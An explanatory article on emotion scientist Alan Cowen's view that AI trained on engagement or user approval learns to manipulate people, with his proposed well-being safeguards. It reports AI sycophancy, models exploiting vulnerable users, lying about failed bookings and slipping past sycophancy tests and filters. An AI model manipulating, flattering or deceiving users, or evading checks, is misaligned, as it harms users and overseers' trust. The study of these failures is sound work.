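# Alan Cowen on the risk of emotional manipulation by AI systems

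## Alan Cowen and AI that responds to emotion

Alan Cowen is an emotion scientist who founded the voice-AI company Hume AI and joined Google DeepMind in January 2026. He has spent most of his career on software that detects emotion in a person's face, voice or choice of words, and for much of that time he has warned that such software can exploit the people who use it. He argues that an AI system that can tell when someone is lonely or in a bad mood will exploit that if its makers train it to hold attention or to sell, but will help the person if they train it on people's long-term well-being. The Hume Initiative, a nonprofit that Cowen started alongside the company, uses the term "empathic AI" for any technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion.

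### Career and companies

Cowen earned a doctorate in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Eyu in *A Devotion to Emotion*, and began working part-time at Google while still a graduate student. He told Brett in the 2023 interview *Empathy in AI* that he had meant to become a professor, but the pandemic stopped academic hiring, so he stayed at Google longer than planned. Aegis Ventures, one of his investors, says in its profile *Dr. Alan Cowen, PhD* that he led the Affective Computing team there. He also advised startups and Facebook.

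Cowen's worry about manipulation dates from this period, when he was consulting for some of the social media companies that were finding their recommendation algorithms could keep people on a platform in ways that did them no good. He told Brett that *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, had sharpened his thinking. Both books discuss what happens when a very capable machine pursues a goal that its makers specified badly.

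Cowen left Google in 2021 to found Hume AI. The Hume Initiative, which writes ethical rules for empathic AI, followed soon after. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022), an episode of the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, he said the company was the initiative's only funder. Both are named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who wrote that reason is and ought only to be the slave of the passions. Cowen treats that line as a design principle. In an October 2025 interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 843 transcript* (2025), he said there is "no other moral good besides people feeling happy" or having other positive emotions, and that AI reasoning should have no other purpose. Many philosophers would also count truth or freedom as moral goods.

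Cowen left the company in January 2026. In a press release of 22 January, Hume AI (2026) announced that he had joined Google, that Google would license some of Hume's technology non-exclusively, and that Andrew Ettinger, previously chief revenue officer at the data supplier Appen, would become chief executive. Wired reported the same day that Google DeepMind was also hiring several of Hume's top engineers, and that the group would help build voice and emotion technology into Google's most advanced models; PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* relays that account. Hume had raised $74 million by then, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), which compared the arrangement to Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf. In such deals, a large company gets the people and the technology without the regulatory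 scrutiny that a takeover usually brings.

Cowen's latest comments on manipulation found so far are from the TWiT interview of October 2025, before he took his job at Google. That matters a little because Google makes most of its money from advertising, and in 2023 Cowen illustrated the danger with a chatbot built to earn advertising revenue.

Hume AI has moved from building voice assistants towards supplying the companies that build them. Baum's *Building Voice Models Is No Longer a Modeling Problem*, a company post from the month of the deal, lists what it offers AI laboratories: speech recordings tagged with more than 200 emotions, human ratings of a laboratory's own models, and a "voice gym" of practice scenarios for collecting preferences for further training. Hume AI's *About* page describes the business as a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI. According to Hume AI's *Expression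 Measurement API FAQ*, the company retired its older tool for measuring expressions in June 2026. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* describes the replacement, which scores expression in voice, face and text. Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* presents another product, which answers questions about a recording. One sample question is what emotion a customer is exhibiting. Hume still trains its own models, but in much of this business the customer decides what to train a model for, and Cowen thinks that decision is the one that matters.

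### What an expression shows

Cowen's research starts from a disagreement with the standard list of emotions. Around 1970 the psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise six facial expressions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise. Researchers then spent decades collecting pictures of people posing them. Cowen told the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that these "basic six" capture only about 30% of what people perceive in an expression. On its website, Hume AI instead gives the figure as 30% of the emotions that people experience. These are different claims, and neither comes with a citation, so the number is best treated as rough.

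In Cowen's laboratory studies, listeners in the United States could tell apart at least 24 meanings in laughs, sighs, gasps and other wordless sounds, according to Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*. Listeners in the United States and India recognised at least 12 of the same meanings in the pitch and rhythm of speech when the words stayed the same. Cowen interprets such results through semantic space theory, which treats emotions as positions in a continuous space with many dimensions, where one feeling shades into the next. Other researchers dispute how far his methods support this theory. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* relays one objection, that his statistics favour emotion categories chosen in advance.

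All of this concerns what people perceive. Cowen does not claim that software can detect what the person with the sad face actually feels. "We never believed in mind reading," he told TWiT. He considers emotions internal, subjective and impossible to measure directly, but says that expressions are observable and carry information.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study from Cowen's own research programme, examines how much information facial expressions carry. It covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported what each video made them feel, and the researchers found 21 dimensions of emotion in those reports. Facial movements predicted at least 12 of the 21, well over the traditional six basic emotions, "despite massive individual differences" in what people felt. Up to nine kinds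 of feeling still had no dependable sign in the face, and a pattern across tens of thousands of reactions is not enough to interpret one person's reaction with confidence.

This kind of data is hard to collect because an algorithm trained on labelled pictures learns anything that correlates with the labels. Posed photographs are mostly front-lit and front-facing, and models trained on them do badly with ordinary faces in ordinary light. Pictures from the internet are more varied, but the people who rate them make assumptions based on more than the face. People tend to see a person in sunglasses as proud, Cowen said on the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, so an algorithm trained on their ratings will label everyone in sunglasses as proud. Sports clothes similarly suggest triumph or disappointment, regardless of the face. At Google, Cowen had trained what he considered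 probably the best model of this type, but it captured only about half of what people take from an expression because his team had to discard so many predictions distorted by these biases.

Hume addressed this by running experiments. Participants around the world saw randomly assigned images, videos or other material, or did randomly assigned tasks, which the researchers had picked to provoke as many emotions as possible. Because the assignment was random, an older man in the resulting data is no more likely to be sad than a young woman, so age and sex don't help the algorithm predict emotion and it has to rely on the expression. Hume could also train a model to predict which picture or film a person had been looking at, without needing an onlooker's opinion of their face. Cowen said this had removed "some of" the links between who people are and what they express.

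*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* uses a related design. People in six countries imitated the expressions in 4,659 photographs, producing 423,193 new photographs. Because many people had made the same expression, the researchers could separate the expression from the person making it. They identified 28 dimensions of facial expression, 21 of which had very similar meanings across the cultures studied.

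### How a voice model responds to emotion

Hume put most of its later effort into the voice. "I can't believe it" may express delight or despair, and the transcript is the same either way. A traditional voice assistant uses one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read the reply aloud. The speaker's tone is lost in the first step. EVI 3, a voice model Hume launched in May 2025, handles words and sound in a single model.

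Such a model first learns to predict the next token, a small unit of text or recorded speech that a computer can treat as a number. EVI 3 learned first from trillions of tokens of text and then from millions of hours of speech, according to Hume AI's *Announcing EVI 3 API*. Cowen told TWiT that this simple task teaches a model so much because predicting the next line of a podcast requires it to take in everything said so far and form some idea of what the speakers are thinking. The model also learns to match tone. Even with no training beyond prediction, it will whisper back to someone who whispers, because people in the recordings do that.

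In conversation, the user's audio goes straight into the model, which generates words and voice together. Handling both in one model takes some engineering because speech uses many more tokens than text. *TADA* (2026), a paper from Hume, gives an example with 3 text tokens and 25 speech tokens per second. If the two alternate, a model with room for 2,048 tokens can hold only 73 seconds of speech. TADA attaches each stretch of sound to its matching piece of text, so both advance in a single stream and the model can hold 682 seconds. That longer stretch of conversation gives far more evidence of how the user is responding.

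Training a model only to predict makes it a good mimic. Its goals come from post-training, a later stage in which the model tries out replies, a scoring system rewards some of them, and repeated adjustment makes the rewarded kind more common. Cowen told TWiT that Hume post-trains its model "to prefer to do things that evoke positive responses". In the launch announcement, *Introducing EVI 3*, he described something narrower, writing that this stage taught the model to find and improve the preferred qualities of any human voice. People can like the sound of a voice without being better off for having talked to it, and the announcement mentions no training on well-being.

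Cowen also reported a test of how well EVI 3 recognizes emotion in speech. Participants acted out nine emotions, one at a time, while asking the same question of EVI 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o, without knowing which model they were using. They rated EVI 3 more accurate on eight of the nine. Hume ran the test itself, and because the participants were acting, the result covers only the recognition of expressed emotion, not of what people actually feel. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents Hume's 2026 benchmark of more than 40 voice models, which found that the models are better at speaking than at listening and that some still rely mainly on the speaker's words.

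None of this requires a machine to feel anything, and Cowen would prefer that it didn't, because people would then have to take its feelings into account. He distinguishes predicting what someone feels, which he calls cognitive empathy and which a psychopath can do well, from sharing the feeling. He wants AI to show "empathic concern", which means behaving as though people's feelings matter.

### Objectives, proxies and the alignment problem

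According to Cowen, whether a system behaves that way depends mainly on its objective, the quantity it is trained to increase. A navigation app's objective might be minutes saved on a journey. For commercial products, the objective is often engagement, which is how much and how often people use them. A video app with that objective counts a late night of viewing as a success whether or not the viewer enjoyed it.

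Engagement is popular partly because it is easy to count. Well-being is harder to measure. The Hume Initiative defines it as the experience of living a good life, and measures it by what people report and by objective signs such as health. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to measure. A barber who judges haircuts by customers' smiles is using a proxy, and it misleads him when a polite customer smiles at a haircut he hates. Cowen told Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that engagement is often a fair guide to whether people want to spend time on something, but he objects that nobody knows in every case how an algorithm is raising it.

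Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. For example, it may call a business plan brilliant despite an obvious flaw. Cowen told TWiT that sycophancy comes from "optimizing for signals that are too shallow". In this example, training takes into account the user's pleasure at the compliment but not the savings he loses a year later.

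The alignment problem underlies these cases. It is the difficulty of making an AI pursue what people want or value rather than a flawed stand-in for it. In the 2022 podcast, Cowen illustrated it with a household robot whose hungry owner asks for the most delicious healthy meal it can make from whatever is in the kitchen. The robot cooks the owner's cat, which is in the kitchen and is lean meat. This meets every condition the robot was given, because nobody thinks to tell a robot not to cook the cat. Cowen argued that if the robot had learned from the owner's everyday expressions how happy the cat made them, it could have worked out that cooking it was a bad idea.

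## How Cowen thinks AI comes to manipulate people

In Cowen's account, AI systems come to manipulate people when they have plenty of information about how people react but their objective gives no weight to how people's lives go. The robot that cooks the cat, by contrast, has too little information about its owner.

### From a narrow objective to exploitation

Cowen made this argument most fully in his 2023 interview with Brett. A company gives an algorithm a narrow objective, such as keeping people in an app. The algorithm gets data on how people respond to each thing it shows them, so it can learn what makes them stay. It has no representation of what people like or dislike, or of right and wrong, so it keeps any method that makes them stay longer. Improving the app would work, but exploiting people may work too and is sometimes easier.

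Cowen's mildest example is clickbait, since a misleading headline gets the click whether or not the article delivers. He also said that showing people with addictions things related to their addiction is, as far as the objective goes, "a perfectly fine way to keep people engaged". His worst case is a search chatbot whose maker earns money from advertising and so wants people to use it more. The chatbot might learn to exploit users' low self-esteem or depression, or to get them to take more drugs, because these things keep them coming back. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and without the chatbot having any concept of self-esteem, as long as certain replies to certain people lead to longer conversations.

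Emotional cues make it easier for AI systems to find people's weak points. In 2022 Cowen gave Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots the example of someone in a bad mood because their late-night food order has fallen through. An app might pick this up from another app, or from the way the person phrased a search. When the person taps an unrelated notification, the app shows them a provocative comment thread because people in that mood tend to get drawn in. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* says that envy, greed and moral outrage can also drive engagement, and warns that algorithms could reinforce unhealthy temptations when people are most vulnerable to them.

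In AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, Cowen says that Hume's own model can predict which emotions a sentence will evoke, which is the ability that emotional manipulation requires. Such a model can predict which sentence will comfort someone, and also which one will make them feel guilty about logging off.

Cowen shows that exploitation can happen, but not how often it works better than honest improvement. An app that makes people miserable may lose them. Cowen gave Brett no figures and did not name the social media companies where he first saw the problem. He expects it to get worse as AI gets smarter, because a capable enough system could get past content filters much as a psychopath avoids setting off alarms.

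### Accidents, fraud and attachment

In 2023, Cowen considered this accidental harm more pressing than deliberate misuse, because a developer with the best of intentions can still cause it. His main example of manipulative misuse was phone fraud. Someone could run a million copies of a model that sounds human, call every elderly person in the United States at once, and emotionally manipulate them into giving their credit card details. A better objective would not prevent this, because the fraudster chooses the objective.

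According to Tom's Guide's *AI voice cloning is exploding*, Hume at first refused to offer voice cloning, then changed its mind because so many people with legitimate uses had asked for it. In the same article, Cowen said that people should be wary of fake voices on the phone and that the whole industry needs to address the problem. By October 2025, he told TWiT, Hume could clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of speech.

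He also worries about people becoming attached to AI. In Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, from April 2024, he said that an AI character optimized for engagement can manipulate people into feeling an inappropriate sympathy for it. On TWiT, the host Leo Laporte read him a warning that loneliness pushes people to seek company, so an AI that relieves it might weaken their motivation to form real relationships. Cowen agreed that this was a concern. He said people would be worse off if they "fell in love with robots and isolated ...", and he proposed training AI on long-term well-being. This harm is hard to see in any single conversation, because someone might enjoy every evening with a chatbot and still miss out on friends they would otherwise have made.

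Cowen was more relaxed about Dot, an augmented-reality character from the games company Niantic that speaks through Hume's voice model. When Laporte suggested that children might befriend it, Cowen compared this to empathizing with a character in a film. The comparison is weak because a film character can't reply or adjust to the child's tone of voice.

### How his view of engagement changed

In April 2022 Cowen still defended engagement as "not necessarily a bad proxy", and he thought the usual ways of optimizing algorithms had mostly been good proxies for well-being too. In *Episode 23 Well-being*, a Hume AI podcast from about the same time, he argued that technology companies were not simply maximizing engagement at all costs.

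He sounded more worried in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. He told Brett that accidental misalignment had become a more pressing issue than he would have predicted because AI had progressed so fast. In 2024 he said that AI characters should not be optimized for engagement at all. In October 2025 he said more generally that "across most applications, optimizing for engagement is going to be an issue."

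So Cowen went from seeing engagement as a fair measure with exceptions to seeing it as a problem in most cases. He cited no new finding for this shift, and the most likely reason is that the products changed. A recommendation algorithm can only choose among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot can write whatever sentence works best on the person using it. The shift also fits his expectation in 2022 that misaligned objectives would matter more as AI became smarter and gained more control over people's surroundings.

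### Whether manipulation depends only on the goal

Paris Martineau, a Consumer Reports journalist who co-hosts the TWiT programme, told Cowen that the Hume Initiative's guidelines prohibit manipulation, but that using someone's emotional state to craft a satisfying response is "kind of by definition emotional manipulation". She asked where the line was. Cowen replied that manipulation and personalization don't differ "other than what the end goal is". He argued that nobody would say of another human, "this person's manipulating me because they want me to be happy", and said he feels the same way about an AI that steers people towards their long-term well-being.

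But people do say this about other humans. Suppose a mother fakes chest pains to stop her son from moving abroad with a violent partner. She may want only his happiness, and she may be right about the partner, but if he finds out, he will still say she manipulated him.

Suppose a voice assistant correctly predicts that a widower would be happier living near his daughter. It waits until an evening when he sounds lonely, then suggests the move without mentioning that he would have to give up his garden. He moves and is happier. By Cowen's definition this is personalization, even though the assistant chose the moment when he was least able to think the move over and withheld something he would have wanted to know.

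Philosophers who care about autonomy object to covert emotional steering, whatever its result. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), citing earlier work by Susser and colleagues and by Botes, summarizes their view that such steering is wrong because it treats a person as someone whose behaviour can be managed rather than as a rational decision-maker. This doesn't rule out ordinary tact. A nurse who speaks softly to a frightened patient is responding to an emotion, but the patient can see what she is doing and can still think about the treatment. Similarly, a film may set out to make people cry, but they know that when they buy tickets.

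Cowen was closer to this view in 2022, when he said that an algorithm shouldn't use emotional cues to get people to do something they "otherwise wouldn't want to do", and that people should be able to know how it uses those cues. The widower's assistant fails the second test and probably the first. Cowen could reply that losing control over one's decisions is bad for well-being. That reply is harder for him to make than for most people, because he holds that positive emotions are the only moral good, and the widower never finds out.

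Cowen is right that the same ability serves both purposes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but warns that a model that has learned someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to persuade that person very effectively. The paper also describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually changes what people want to suit its own objective. They may then honestly report that they are satisfied, which makes it difficult to judge the system by the goal.

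### Models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to Cowen's mechanism. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different conversation openings.

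Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug abuse, theft or violence when the user wanted that encouragement. In another scenario, where a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

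The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The result resembles the feed Cowen describes, which provokes people in a bad mood, except that the model was optimised for approval rather than time spent.

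Such a model is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the version trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model switched from lying to subtler discouragement.

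No real people took part, and the researchers built in the vulnerability. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a weakness, but not how many people have one. Williams and colleagues point out that 2% is a small share and report the same general pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In 2023 Cowen criticized the practice of training chatbots on ratings from a single group of people. He wanted systems to adapt to each user by learning from that user's emotional expressions. Two findings by Williams and colleagues complicate this proposal. When paid raters provide the feedback, the model usually has no information about them, so it can't tailor its tactics to their individual weaknesses. Training on feedback from users removes that protection.

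The other finding concerns the end goal. When the researchers let the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, and Cowen could say the real goal was approval, since that is what the training rewarded. Still, anyone who can read a model's explanations but doesn't know how its developer trained it would find his definition hard to apply.

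### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder version of this happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

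OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had noticed the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked it. The company later said it hadn't fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

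This is good evidence for the accidental harm that Cowen described in 2023. OpenAI did not set out to make people angry or impulsive, and users' immediate approval helped cause the problem and get the update released. But the company changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Its account also contains no indication that the model singled out vulnerable people. Cowen's remark about shallow signals came six months later and closely matches OpenAI's explanation, so it adds little independent support. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further than the company and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

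*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for optimizing language models for well-being, explains how rewarding approval can go wrong even when users want only comfort. If raters prefer affirming replies, a model may fail to learn the difference between supporting a person and endorsing what they believe. The paper cites reports of users who told a chatbot they were frightened by what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation when it could have suggested a mundane explanation.

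### Sycophancy without a bad objective

Later research suggests that sycophancy also has causes Cowen's argument leaves out. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user had stated a belief. The researchers trained the models for tone and did not reward engagement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* found that models also become more sycophantic when the conversation has emotional content. Both results matter for a company like Hume, whose voice models are supposed to sound empathetic and respond to emotion.

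Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. After the models had learned to copy example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the tendency to protect users' self-image rose from 53% to 84% when the model learned from the examples, then to 88% with preference training.

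These were small models, and their preference training used ready-made datasets, not ratings from live users. The results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's account, because a model may learn most of its sycophancy from examples and user feedback may then add more. But if Yang and colleagues' findings also hold for large commercial models, a better post-training objective would come too late to prevent most of the flattery. Developers would also have to change the examples their models learn from.

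## The safeguards Cowen proposes

Cowen's main safeguard is for developers to change AI's training objective to people's well-being. He told TWiT that this means using "every sign you can possibly collect" over long periods, from what people report to how often they fall ill.

Cowen also wants well-being to take priority over an AI's other goals. *Hume AI's Enterprise Playbook*, a write-up of a podcast interview, quotes him as calling this "an overriding interest in human well-being". A developer could attempt this in two ways. The first is to add well-being to the reward, so that a shop's assistant is rewarded for both sales and contented customers, but then a big enough sale makes up for some harm. The second is to treat well-being as a limit, so that the assistant discards every reply it predicts would leave the customer worse off, then picks the remaining reply most likely to sell. Cowen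 doesn't spell out either version in these interviews, but only the second fits the word "overriding".

Cowen thinks people could trust such an AI more than they trust each other, because a human adviser has their own well-being to look after, while an AI has no competing objective "if it's built the right way". However, the company that builds the AI does have a competing objective.

### Pleasant reactions and good outcomes

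Hume AI has described its own training in narrower terms. *Emotional intelligence for any application*, an older Hume product page, advertises a voice model that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In the blog post *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (2024), a software developer objected to similar wording, arguing that Hume had trained the model to produce positive expressions, "not good outcomes". Such a model might lie or use its tone of voice to manipulate the listener into a happy reaction.

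In the 2025 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained for warmth made more errors, which lends this objection some support. Someone who asks a warm model whether an old family remedy works may enjoy a wrong answer and be worse off for it. The experiment didn't directly test Hume's method, because the researchers did not reward users' reactions. They didn't train on well-being either, so Cowen could say that the result shows what happens when developers stop at pleasantness. That is a fair reply, but his approach then depends on how developers measure well-being, and a measure that can't distinguish a pleasant wrong answer from a right one will reproduce the problem.

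Long-term measures would help, but the data is scarce and hard to learn from. Suppose a woman talks to an assistant 300 times in a year, changes jobs in March, and ends the year happier. The developer can't easily tell whether the assistant helped, let alone which of its thousands of replies to reward.

### Asking other people to listen

As a stopgap, Cowen's company Hume plays people's conversations with its AI to others, with permission and in controlled settings, and asks whether the conversation was good for the person. Cowen told TWiT that people are "pretty good at that". For example, they usually react negatively if they hear someone falling in love with a chatbot. Their judgments don't take a year to collect, and each one applies to a particular conversation.

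Listeners also have the advantage of not being flattered. A man may be delighted to hear that his business plan is brilliant, while a listener notices that the chatbot never asked how he would pay the rent. If the chatbot doesn't know the listener, it also can't exploit the listener's personal weaknesses, a protection that Williams and colleagues saw in paid raters.

Cowen gave no figures for how accurate the listeners are. Checking their accuracy would require the long-term data they are supposed to replace. They also hear only one evening's conversation, which may be pleasant even if the person has stayed in for 200 evenings in a row.

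Listeners also may not know whether the chatbot's claims were true. When the TWiT co-host Jeff Jarvis asked about propaganda, Cowen said that where facts come from is "not really something that we focus on". Hume assumes that a claim is true and asks whether the conversation was good for the person in light of it, so other safeguards have to catch falsehoods first. If they fail, listeners could approve a kind and patient conversation about a treatment that doesn't work.

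Hume now sells a similar but automated method. Hume AI's *Audio Decisions API* describes a model that takes a recording and a question and estimates what share of human raters would give each answer. An estimate of 0.5 means that raters would be split. A developer could use the model to screen far more conversations than people could listen to, but each file can be at most five minutes long, and Hume's examples are questions such as whether a voice agent interrupts the caller. Hume also advises customers to break up broad questions such as whether an agent handled a call well, and "Was this good for her?" is even broader.

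### Concern without feelings

An AI trained this way would show the empathic concern that Cowen wants, without having feelings of its own. He told TWiT that human emotions evolved to help people survive and reproduce. A language model instead learns to predict words and then to prefer replies that are good for the user. It can sound sad because it has learned how sad people sound, so even if it had feelings, there is no reason to think they would match what it says.

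Feelings would also give the AI interests that could conflict with the user's. A companion chatbot that suffered whenever its user logged off would have a reason to keep her talking. Cowen said that if an AI does have feelings, they should align perfectly with the user's, and that the AI should never be happier because the user is sad.

However, the user hears only the concern in the AI's voice. Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, and Vian Bakir consider the display of concern itself risky. In a guest post that discusses Hume's collaboration with the AI company Anthropic, they list deception and psychological dependency among the dangers of what they call emulated empathy. They also ask whose interests the AI serves. Cowen's choice of objective addresses the question of interests, but it addresses dependency only if the developer's measures detect it, and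 it doesn't stop a lonely person from believing that the AI cares.

### The six principles

The Hume Initiative has tried to turn these ideas into rules developers can follow. Its ethics committee began with six principles: beneficence, emotional primacy, scientific legitimacy, inclusivity, transparency and consent. According to the Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles*, the other five derive from beneficence, which permits an empathic technology only if its benefits to well-being substantially outweigh its harms. Scientific legitimacy means backing claims with rigorous research, and inclusivity means testing the product on every group it affects. Transparency and consent require that people have the information they need to decide about a product and that they continue to agree to its use.

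Emotional primacy deals most directly with manipulation. Under this safeguard, developers should build empathic technology to serve people's emotional well-being, not treat emotion as a means to an end. The committee warns that an AI that takes in emotional behaviour and optimizes for a third party's goal, such as purchases, engagement or habit formation, can learn to exploit people's emotions. Developers may still choose to make people laugh more or get angry less, but they should base that choice on measures of users' well-being. Laughter and anger must not become a "lever introduced to, or discovered by, the algorithm" for someone else's goal.

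The words "discovered by" mean that a company can break the rule without intending to. Suppose an insurer trains a voice assistant to sell policies, and the assistant learns, without being told to frighten customers, that people with a tremor in their voice buy more cover after hearing about house fires. The insurer has then broken the rule. Because a model like EVI 3 takes in the sound of the user's voice directly, the insurer can't comply by deleting a column of emotion labels. The safest way to comply is not to train such a model on sales. The assistant could still slow down and speak gently to an anxious customer, as long as it did so for the customer's sake.

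The principles are stricter than the definition Cowen gave TWiT, which separates manipulation from personalization only by the end goal. The assistant that steered the widower into moving might pass a test of his later happiness, but it would fail on transparency and consent. The committee also holds that the people affected are the best judges of whether a technology is good for them. This is hard to reconcile with asking strangers to judge users' conversations, at least when the strangers and the user disagree.

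### Measuring well-being

The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* advises developers to combine several measures, because none is perfect, and to check that improving one doesn't worsen another. It also advises them to preserve the variety of people's emotions. People watch horror films to be frightened, so an AI that removed every negative emotion would not be helping them. The measures fall into three tiers.

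| Tier | What people report | Objective signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1: day to day | Current emotions; mental health surveys | Expressions in face, voice and language; self-harm and substance abuse |
| 2: longer term | Emotions over the past day, week or month; satisfaction with life; altruism | Sleep and physical health; progress towards goals; job loss; accurate beliefs |
| 3: less direct | Satisfaction with the product; repeated informed consent | Sweating, pupil dilation and heart rate variability |

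Satisfaction with the product ranks low because people can be satisfied with something that harms them. The Initiative's example is tobacco.

Tracking these measures alone can't show what caused a change. Lonely people may be more likely to download a companion chatbot, so its users may be lonelier than average even if it helps them. The Initiative therefore asks developers to run A/B tests before they deploy an algorithm. The developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups' well-being.

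After release, the amount of monitoring depends on an app's risk and number of users. An app is high-risk if it deals with a high-risk area or if people use it for more than an hour a day on average. A companion chatbot with 1.2 million daily users who average 70 minutes would be high-risk, so its developer should track at least four measures in at least 10,000 randomly sampled users every day and give the public access to anonymized results. At least two of the measures must come from Tier 1 and another from Tier 1 or 2. If the same number of people used a low-risk app for 20 minutes a day, two Tier 1 measures in 2,000 users would be enough. A low-risk app with fewer than 100 daily users needs only informed consent.

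A random sample of 10,000 is big enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share of users who report feeling anxious. But the developer could choose all four measures from Tier 1 and never ask whether people are satisfied with their lives. The Initiative helpfully recommends measuring emotions in the days or weeks after use where possible. The accurate beliefs measure is the most likely to detect a warm model's wrong answers, but it is in Tier 2, so it is optional.

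Averages can also hide a small group that is doing badly. Suppose 98% of users gain 0.1 points on a ten-point scale of well-being and 2% lose 3 points. The average still rises by about 0.04 points. We would expect this pattern from a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which gave harmful advice to the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. The Initiative asks developers to test for harm to particular demographic groups, but people who are gullible or dependent on a chatbot may be spread across all of them.

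### Permitted uses and Hume's terms

Cowen wanted to give developers more than principles. He told Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that if lawmakers adopted broad principles, a judge with no knowledge of AI or emotion science could end up deciding which products complied. The Initiative therefore keeps two lists of uses. It supports those on the first list, in fields such as health, education, communication and the arts, only if developers meet the requirements for each use. The list of unsupported uses is much shorter. AOL reported in 2024 that it covered broad categories such as manipulation and deception, with examples including psychological warfare, deepfakes and "optimising for user engagement".

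Cowen told AOL that Hume lets developers deploy an application only if its use is on a list of supported uses. The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* invites developers to get in touch about a use that isn't on the list.

Hume is supposed to enforce these safeguards by contract. In 2022 Cowen said that its terms of use required every customer to follow the guidelines and that anyone pursuing an unsupported use couldn't access the platform. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines*, a page for developers, applies the same requirement to all commercial applications. A Hume product manager told the software developer who wrote the 2024 blog post that the company vetted every app for compliance.

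The company's main legal documents are much less specific. Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (July 2025) bans impersonation, encouraging self-harm and exploiting minors, among other things. It also requires customers to disclose when people are dealing with an AI agent, which serves the principle of transparency. But it doesn't mention engagement or the Initiative. One heading begins with "Manipulate", but the items under it cover matters such as fake accounts, political campaigning and training other AI systems without authorization, and none is about manipulating a user's emotions.

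Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 5 October, don't mention engagement or the Initiative either. They forbid any action that "risks harm to others" and incorporate any other guidelines that Hume posts or links to on its service. The developer page probably counts as one of these guidelines, and it still appears in the index of Hume AI's *Documentation*. So Hume could plausibly hold a customer to the ban on optimizing for engagement, but the customer would have to follow a chain of links to learn that the ban exists. Large customers may have more freedom, because an individually negotiated order overrides the standard terms wherever the two conflict.

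Two other clauses fit poorly with the guidelines. Customers may not publish "benchmarks or performance information about the Service", so a cautious customer might hesitate to release the well-being results that the Initiative wants made public. Hume may also train its products on the data that customers provide, and it makes those customers responsible for getting the necessary consents, so people who talk to a customer's app depend on that customer to ask for their consent.

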